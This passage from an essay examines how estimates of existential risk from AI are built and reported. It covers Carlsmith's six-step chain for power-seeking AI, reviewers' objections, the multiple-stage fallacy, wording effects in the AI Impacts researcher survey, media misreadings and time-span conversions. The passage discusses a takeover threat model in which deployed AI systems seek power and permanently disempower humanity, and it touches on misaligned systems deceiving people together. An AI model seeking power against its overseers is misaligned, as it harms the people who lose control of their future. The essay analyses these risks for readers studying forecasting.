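| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
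| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

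The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. As the last column shows, the same beliefs also give 8% if such systems become possible, and 25% if it also turns out that there are strong incentives to build them and that making them safe is much harder. Someone who heard Carlsmith say "25%" in a discussion of what happens if alignment is hard, and someone who read "5%" in his abstract, would have no reason to suspect that both figures express one view.

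Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step assumes that the first four have already happened. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very different from the loss of all human power. He still gave this step 40% because a world that had already suffered so much damage from AI seeking power would be in serious trouble. A forecast of 40% made today, without assuming the first four steps, would be far above anything he believed.

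He regarded 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, because one could happen even if some of the steps don't hold. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes people using obedient AI to do terrible things, so it isn't an estimate of AI risk as a whole.

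In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of his views had changed or by how much. A change to the first step alone couldn't explain the rise, because even certainty about it would have brought the total to only 8% with the other figures unchanged. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, would be enough to reach 10%.

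### Where his reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to respond to the report. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought the risk was substantially lower, mainly because he disagreed about the last two steps. He expected any AI that began to cause havoc to face opposition from many other advanced AI systems and from governments, which could cut off its supply of chips or bomb its data centres. He compared misaligned AI to powerful states and companies, whose ambitions competition usually limits. He argued that AI systems could overcome this opposition only if they went wrong in the same way and deceived people together, which he found implausible.

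Carlsmith replied that the systems wouldn't need to cooperate. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though humans compete and fight among themselves. And if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones, so their failures will be correlated even if the systems don't coordinate. He thought the main disagreement was over whether people would remain competitive with misaligned systems, given realistic levels of human coordination and the AI tools people still control.

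A difference of this kind can change the total substantially. If a reviewer accepted Carlsmith's first four figures but halved the last two, the product would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got results from about 1% to 40%. In an earlier version, the low end was 0.1%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

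Other readers thought 5% was too low. One, commenting on Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that 5% means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. The world seemed to this commenter to be heading for exactly that catastrophe, in which case a careful study shouldn't have ended up so confident of the opposite. The commenter suspected that the method was at fault.

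### Do long chains understate the risk?

The suspected fault was the multiple-stage fallacy, which Shapira also raised against Adelstein's 2.6%. The name comes from a 2016 essay by Yudkowsky. Its main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would need to get through and given each a probability of 50%, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

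Yudkowsky's main criticism was that people treat the stages as too independent. A small invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with a probability of 45%. Before the race starts, each stage taken alone has a probability of exactly 50%. But the chance of passing all six is

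0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 8.1%

which is five times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the halves. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, and has a 68% chance of passing the other two.

Multiplying still works if each probability is conditional on success in the earlier stages, as in Adelstein's calculation, and these probabilities rise as the race goes on. Yudkowsky argued that people find it hard to raise them enough, because imagining four surprising victories affects them less than seeing four. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, which avoided the formal error, but he acknowledged that he might not have fully imagined the earlier steps coming true.

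Yudkowsky also thought that people often leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as Carlsmith's case of someone who builds dangerous systems out of curiosity. His remaining criticism, which Shapira also made, was that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability.

To test for this, Carlsmith restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and had tried to keep the two consistent. He said the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

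His main reply was that guessing the probability of a catastrophe in one go has the opposite problem. If a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, the guesser may not notice how many there are. On the forum he added that people who rejected his 5% would probably disagree with particular steps, and that he had yet to hear of an omitted route that would account for most of the risk. He doubted that the omitted routes together made up more than half of it. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

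The programmer Jeff Kaufman (2016) also defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had given, as an especially bad example, Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and knew of only one likely route to success. He conceded that an early version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which is close to what Yudkowsky warned about, but he had since corrected it.

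Kaufman's best evidence was that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at which visitors pass each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each rate and soon finds out whether the total was right, and nobody can do either for AI takeover. Commenters in both debates also said that good forecasters of world events break questions down this way, although one of them recalled using at most four steps.

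*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many routes to it, giving each a moderate probability and adding them up. Ten routes to disaster at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one is 65% if they are independent and only 10% if they always occur together. People rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they say AI could go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

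### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Carlsmith's shifting central estimate points to another way in which a chain can mislead. Suppose an argument has two steps, and someone can't decide whether each deserves 20% or 80%, with the two values equally plausible. If the doubts about the steps are unrelated, there are four equally likely combinations:

- 20% × 20% = 4%
- 20% × 80% = 16%
- 80% × 20% = 16%
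- 80% × 80% = 64%

The median of these products is 16%, but the mean is 25%. The mean is the right figure for how likely the event is. In a hundred cases like this one, we would expect the event to happen 25 times, mostly from the 64% combination. Reporting the "typical" result of 16% leaves out much of the risk. The ratio of mean to median grows as steps are added. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.4%.

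Doubts about different steps are often related. If alignment is harder than Carlsmith thought, his third, fourth and fifth steps all become more likely. In the two-step example, suppose the right probability is either 20% for both steps or 80% for both. The product is then 4% or 64%, and the mean rises to 34%. Multiplying the average for each step, 50% × 50%, still gives 25%. So a person can make a sensible best guess for every step, multiply correctly and still get a lower risk than their own beliefs imply, because a single mistake could affect several steps.

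### If the argument is sound

A calculated probability also depends on a condition that its author can't remove by adding another step, namely that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with the law of total probability. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it isn't, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

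A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. For example, a report might put that probability at one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. For that reader, the overall probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

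Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with tiny risks, such as that of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They note that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when a serious flaw is very unlikely, but an informal argument about technology that doesn't exist yet is much less secure than a calculation in physics. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% if his argument is sound but thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. If the risk is 20% when the argument is unsound, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. If it is 1%, the overall estimate is 3.8%.

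Almost any mistake in the one-in-a-billion report would mean that the true risk is higher. With a figure like 5%, doubt about the argument can raise or lower the estimate, so a reader has to decide what they would believe if the argument failed. Carlsmith himself felt that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong. He said he had tried, hazily, to allow for this in his probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% for the same reason may be counting the doubt twice.

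## How surveys turn many answers into one figure

A survey adds a further step, because someone has to combine many people's estimates into a single figure. The best-known example is that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. This figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year.

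Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another round in 2024. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) wrote that its results were coming soon, but they hadn't appeared on AI Impacts' blog by 16 April 2026. Opinion may have shifted since 2023. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, but the difference in results is a reason not to treat the 2023 figures as current opinion.

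### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause or the time period.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
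| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The loss-of-control version had a higher median and mean than the general version, even though it should get a probability no higher. If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction, so the general version covers that case. It also covers other routes to extinction, such as people using obedient AI to make weapons.

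Different researchers answered each version, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce groups with similar views. If everyone would give the narrower outcome a probability no higher than the broader one, the median and mean for the narrower outcome could exceed those for the broader one only by chance.

Chance could explain why the medians differ between versions of the question. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that almost nobody gives an answer like 7%, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. The 51.4% must come from the version about loss of control, the only one with a median of 10%, and equals 340 of its 661 respondents. If ten of them had answered 5% instead,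 the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%. The commentary suggests that the "real" median is closer to 8%, which is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't measure it.

The gap between the means is harder to dismiss. It is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round had far fewer respondents but gave the same order, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

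### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

The LessWrong commentary suggests the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination and social justice. Most judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

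Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the AI survey. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in a given year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question also covered floods caused by California earthquakes. As in the AI survey, different people answered each version, so nobody could compare the two and notice the inconsistency.

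Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation, called support theory, in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence and how many scenarios it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description of the same event usually brings more to mind and so has more support. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, one group of students estimated that 58% of deaths come from natural causes. A second group estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

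In the AI survey, suppose a researcher's support is 5 for "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment and 95 for the alternative. The judged probability is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. If the words "human inability to control" remind the researcher of arguments about AI systems that resist being switched off, the support of 5 might rise to 10. The judged probability would then be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, although the researcher has learned nothing new.

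The theory doesn't imply that the lower answer is better. People who read the general version may forget about a danger that they would take seriously if someone mentioned it, in which case 5% is too low. Or mentioning a vivid danger may lead them to exaggerate it. A simpler possibility is that some people read the loss-of-control version as a conditional question. They assumed that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and estimated only how likely extinction or disempowerment would then be. That estimate could correctly be higher than the general one. The survey provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

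Almost all the respondents also answered a question that asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The respondents' answers to the three versions of the extinction question averaged 16.6%.

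The 9% is the lower figure, even though it assumes very powerful AI and its category seems at least as wide. Support theory offers a possible explanation. The divided question lists the good and neutral outcomes, which increases the support for the alternatives to disaster, while the extinction questions mention only the disaster. But some respondents may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, in which case their answers would be consistent.

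The effect of wording was even larger for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They acknowledged that if seemingly unimportant wording changes have large effects, even the combined answer to a question may not be an accurate guide.

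### What the median and the mean leave out

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. In this survey, the mean for the general version is more than three times the median because the answers are widely spread. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

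Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, close to the real survey results. The two highest answers account for almost three quarters of the mean, but if both had been 20%, the median would still be 5%.

The same 2023 data therefore support all of these statements:

- The median AI researcher in the survey put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%.
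- The average answer was 16%.
- Up to half of the respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version of the survey paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, uses the third approach in its abstract, giving a range of 38% to 51%. The 38% comes from the question about extremely bad outcomes. A campaigner for strict regulation could choose "half" and an opponent could choose "5%" without either misquoting a number.

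The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean is closer to a combined forecast, because it is the probability someone would hold if they thought each respondent equally likely to be right. But the mean is sensitive to a few extreme answers, including mistakes. If the invented researcher who answered 70% had meant to type 7%, the mean should have been 10.1%, while the median would still be 5%. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* recommends reporting a median of 5–10% and a mean of 9–19%, depending on the question. This fits on one line and shows both the effect of the wording and the spread of the answers.

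Medians also can't be added or subtracted the way one person's probabilities can. Suppose three people each estimate the risk from loss of control and the risk from all other AI causes, and the two risks don't overlap. Each person's two estimates add up to their total for AI risk, but the group's two medians may not add up to its median total.

| | Loss of control | Other AI causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
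| Ana | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Ben | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Chloe | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Each person's parts add up to their total, and the means of the parts add up to the mean total. But the medians of the parts add up to 4%, while the median total is 10%. Ana and Ben are equally worried but about different causes, so neither cause worries most of the group. The medians of the parts can also add up to more than the median total. If Ana answers 5% and 5%, Ben 5% and 0%, and Chloe 0% and 5%, the median of each part is 5%, so the medians add up to 10%, but the median total is only 5%.

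The choice between median and mean changes the estimate of how much risk the researchers expected after the first hundred years. Subtracting the medians gives 5% − 5% = 0, as if they expected none. Subtracting the means gives 16.2% − 14.4% = 1.8 percentage points, though with groups of this size that result could easily be off by two points.

### "Extinction" in the headline

The survey's extinction questions also cover permanent and severe disempowerment, and respondents gave one probability for the two combined. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says she made the category broad to include anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people survived. She lists this as one of the survey's main limitations, since nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their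 comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She therefore warns that calling the results the "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may suggest different causes than disempowerment does.

Her warning applies to the original paper too. Grace and colleagues present these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so journalists who dropped disempowerment were following the researchers' own shorthand. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, for example, reported a 5% chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. That 5% covers both extinction and disempowerment, so the article overstates the median respondent's estimate of extinction unless that person gave no weight to disempowerment.

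Other reports changed the statistics as well:

- Zeff, in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, told Gizmodo's readers that the 5% was the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. For loss of control the median was 10%, so this halved one figure while turning a wider category into extinction.
- IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the mean for both the general and the 100-year version. The means were about three times as high.
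- The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. The 48% refers only to the optimists, meaning those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and to a chance of at least 5%. Among all participants the share was 57.8%, which implies about 78% among those who weren't optimists.

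The most serious confusion concerns the 2016 round of the survey, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the survey's experts as a group "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents, not one in twenty, gave a probability of 5% or more. The post also described them as predicting the outcome, though someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance expects it not to happen.

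Some otherwise careful reports leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which correctly identifies the figure as a mean and includes the period, but mentions only extinction. It then lists individual estimates, including Christiano's 46%, although that figure was for lasting harm rather than extinction.

Other reports present the survey results fairly. The article *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that 48% of respondents in the 2022 round gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". This wording keeps the survey's category and threshold, and makes clear that the figure describes respondents. The figure is dated, however, because the share fell to 38% in 2023.

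### Who answered

Even an accurate summary describes only the people who took part. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took the survey. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. He also objected to questions that ask people to assume machines will outperform humans at everything. The question about extremely bad outcomes includes that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not.

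Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, criticised the survey for asking about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The loss-of-control version gives a rough cause, and it drew higher answers. More detail might make the question clearer, but not necessarily the results less alarming. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. She also thought junior people might be more likely to reply because they get less email.

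AI Impacts answers several of these criticisms in the FAQ. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and the offer of payment gave researchers who weren't worried about AI a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Most importantly, Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so people with a strong interest in AI risk can't be the reason for the overall median.

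This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it can't show what the other 85% think. A researcher who considers the subject silly may have thought little about it and ignored the invitation. In the published figures, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%, roughly 49% of the people who didn't respond would have to do the same. The median could therefore fall below 5% even if nonrespondents were only moderately less worried than respondents.

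Even if every researcher who didn't respond had given a probability of zero, nearly 9% of all those invited would still have given at least 5%. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most demographic groups responded at similar rates, and the exceptions don't all suggest that the survey exaggerated researchers' worry. According to the FAQ, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, but those who did had higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Still, the finding is about half of the respondents to one version, so "half of AI researchers" is the wrong way to describe it.

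Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI risk. Grace replied that much of the money raised for the survey went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that she had little reason to please anyone because funding was easy to find. Her reply does not prove that the choice of questions was neutral, but the wording is public, so readers can judge it for themselves.

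### Other groups, other answers

People who have chosen to work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

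How much more worried the leaders are than AI researchers depends on whether we compare medians or means. The leaders' median is five times the researchers' median on the 100-year version of the AI Impacts question, but their mean is only 2.4 times the researchers' mean. The question the leaders answered also doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic that ended humanity would count.

The respondents' comments show that they didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily a bad future. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans no longer existed in their present form. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people with similar outlooks, which would make the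 answers a poor guide to what experts in general think.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher mean, 50.5%, among people surveyed before an event on the subject at Harvard University. The researchers added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the general AI Impacts question, and some people may have read it as a condition that nobody would interfere. They suggest that the wording, the two years between the surveys and the audience's interest in the topic may all have raised the figure.

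In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. The median was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, nearly the same because the answers were close together. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end.

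Reporting that "241 AI systems agree on 10%" would make the result sound like much stronger evidence than it is. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the published results of human surveys. In their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Anyone who cites the models' 10% as a second opinion on the researchers' 5% may therefore be counting some of the same people's opinions twice.

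## Base rates, time spans and very small probabilities

Even when a 5% or 10% estimate is reported correctly, readers have to work out what a percentage means for an event that can happen only once. Many people misunderstand percentages even in familiar weather forecasts.

### Ten per cent of what?

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what the forecast in the title means. They offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

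About two-thirds of the New Yorkers took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities chose that answer, and their most common choice was that it would rain 30% of the time. Europeans also rated the answer about days as the least appropriate of the three. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

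Someone who reads a chance of rain as a share of hours or districts believes it will certainly rain tomorrow and wonders only when or where. The choice of interpretation made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. On average, those who chose days would take one at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose the region at 51%. Experience with such forecasts didn't help much. Dutch forecasts had included probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam chose the wrong answer.

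Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings of probabilities to a missing reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious when he put it that way.

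People can misread a "10% chance of an AI catastrophe" in similar ways. They might think that the catastrophe would kill 10% of people, or that one expert in ten expects it, which is how the Astral Codex Ten post misread the 2016 survey. The reference class is harder to name than it is for rain, because there are no earlier cases like this one. It has to be either a set of imagined futures or the forecaster's own record. A young woman in Athens used imagined futures when she told the researchers, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." If the class is the forecaster's record, and the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of all the things they call 10% likely will happen.

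### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

People who want to convey how serious a 10% risk is sometimes ask whether you would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The comparison corrects the mistake of hearing 10% as "probably fine", because a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is large wherever the number comes from.

Plane crashes have a base rate, which is how often an event happens in general, before you consider the details of a case. Fewer than one in a million airline flights has a fatal crash, so a 10% chance of a crash would mean that someone had found a terrible fault in that particular plane. Superhuman AI has no comparable base rate to start from.

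*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this difference is only one of degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 although engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned against it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgments, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the options. That is a good reason to take a rough 10% seriously. But the engineers had more evidence than AI forecasters do, because the shuttle fleet had already flown 24 times and some of those flights had damaged the seals that worried them.

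The plane comparison has other weaknesses that matter more for a decision. A passenger who refuses to board is safe and decides only for themselves, but a country that refuses to build superintelligence may not stop others from building it, and not building it would also mean that everyone gives up the benefits. A flight is over in hours, while an estimate of AI risk may cover the rest of the century. A crash kills people, but many people's p(doom) includes futures in which nobody dies. The comparison is therefore fair for a 10% estimate that everyone will die soon after a particular kind of AI arrives, if people could still choose not to build it, but poor for most other 10% estimates.

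### Total risk and added risk

The risk of a catastrophe from AI also differs from the total risk of catastrophe, and may differ from the amount that AI adds to that total. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of spring 2026 gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. Reporting the 15% as the risk from AI would overstate that risk by half.

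If one person held both views, the remaining 5% would be the chance that a catastrophe happens but AI causes none. The chance of a catastrophe from another cause would be slightly higher, about 5.6% if the two kinds are independent, because both could happen in the same century.

Estimating added risk means comparing a world with rapid AI progress to one without it. AI might prevent some disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine development. It might also cause a war that two countries would have fought anyway. In either case, AI would add less than 10 percentage points to the total risk.

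In the slow-progress scenario, the panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median share of the total risk that came from AI was about 30%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a total risk of about 7%. Moving from slow to rapid progress would then raise the total by about 8 points, from 7% to 15%, which is the same as the rise in the AI risk alone, from 2% to 10%. So the experts don't seem to have expected rapid progress to make other catastrophes much more or less likely. This is a rough estimate because it divides one group median by another.

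For rapid progress, the median share was 67%. That happens to equal 10 ÷ 15, but the institute calculated it by working out each respondent's share first and then taking the median. The two methods can give very different results, as three invented experts show:

| | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 15% | 67% |
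| Third expert | 14% | 60% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 23% |

A share also doesn't show how large the risk is. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% and of any catastrophe at 0.3% attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI, just as the median expert does.

Some of the disagreement over AI's share of catastrophic risk may be about classification. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could expect the same pandemic, started by terrorists with some help from a chatbot, and disagree only about whether AI directly caused it.

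### Per year, per decade or by 2100

A missing time span can change the meaning of 10% even more. If the risk is the same every year, then an annual risk *a* produces a total risk over *n* years of

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The term (1 − a)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all *n* years without the event. Counting from the end of 2026, the table applies the formula to four statements that someone could shorten to "a 10% risk".

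| Statement | Risk per year | Risk by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 10% a decade | 1.05% | 54% |
| 10% by the end of 2050 | 0.44% | 28% |
| 10% by the end of 2100 | 0.14% | 10% |

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance per decade expects about seven times as much risk each year as someone who gives it a 10% chance by 2100. If the first person is right and the risk stays constant, the catastrophe is more likely than not to happen this century.

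Few people who study AI expect the risk to be constant. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid progress, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, in each case assuming that no such catastrophe has happened yet. Spreading the 10% evenly would underestimate the risk before 2050. The risk could also be concentrated in a few years around the arrival of very powerful AI, and an annual average would then be wrong for almost every year.

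Annual figures are still useful for comparing risks, as long as both are estimates. In April 2016 *The Atlantic* reported that the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, traces the claim to a report by the Global Priorities Project. The group had taken a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. About one person in 9,395, or roughly 0.01%, dies in a car crash each year.

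The comparison used the same time span for extinction and fatal car crashes, which matters because a risk of 0.1% a year is 9.5% over a century. Comparing that 9.5% with one year of driving would have made extinction look almost 900 times as likely as a fatal crash. The mistake was treating the 0.1% as an estimate. The Stern Review had assumed it for a modelling exercise about how to count effects on future generations, whereas the crash rate comes from counting deaths. The Global Priorities Project published a correction and got *The Atlantic* to change its article. Sandman noticed that the magazine's correction gave the number as .01 instead of .001.

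### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts for several dates and outcomes from 169 superforecasters and experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other participants would say.

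The institute and its co-author Rose Hadshar report these medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

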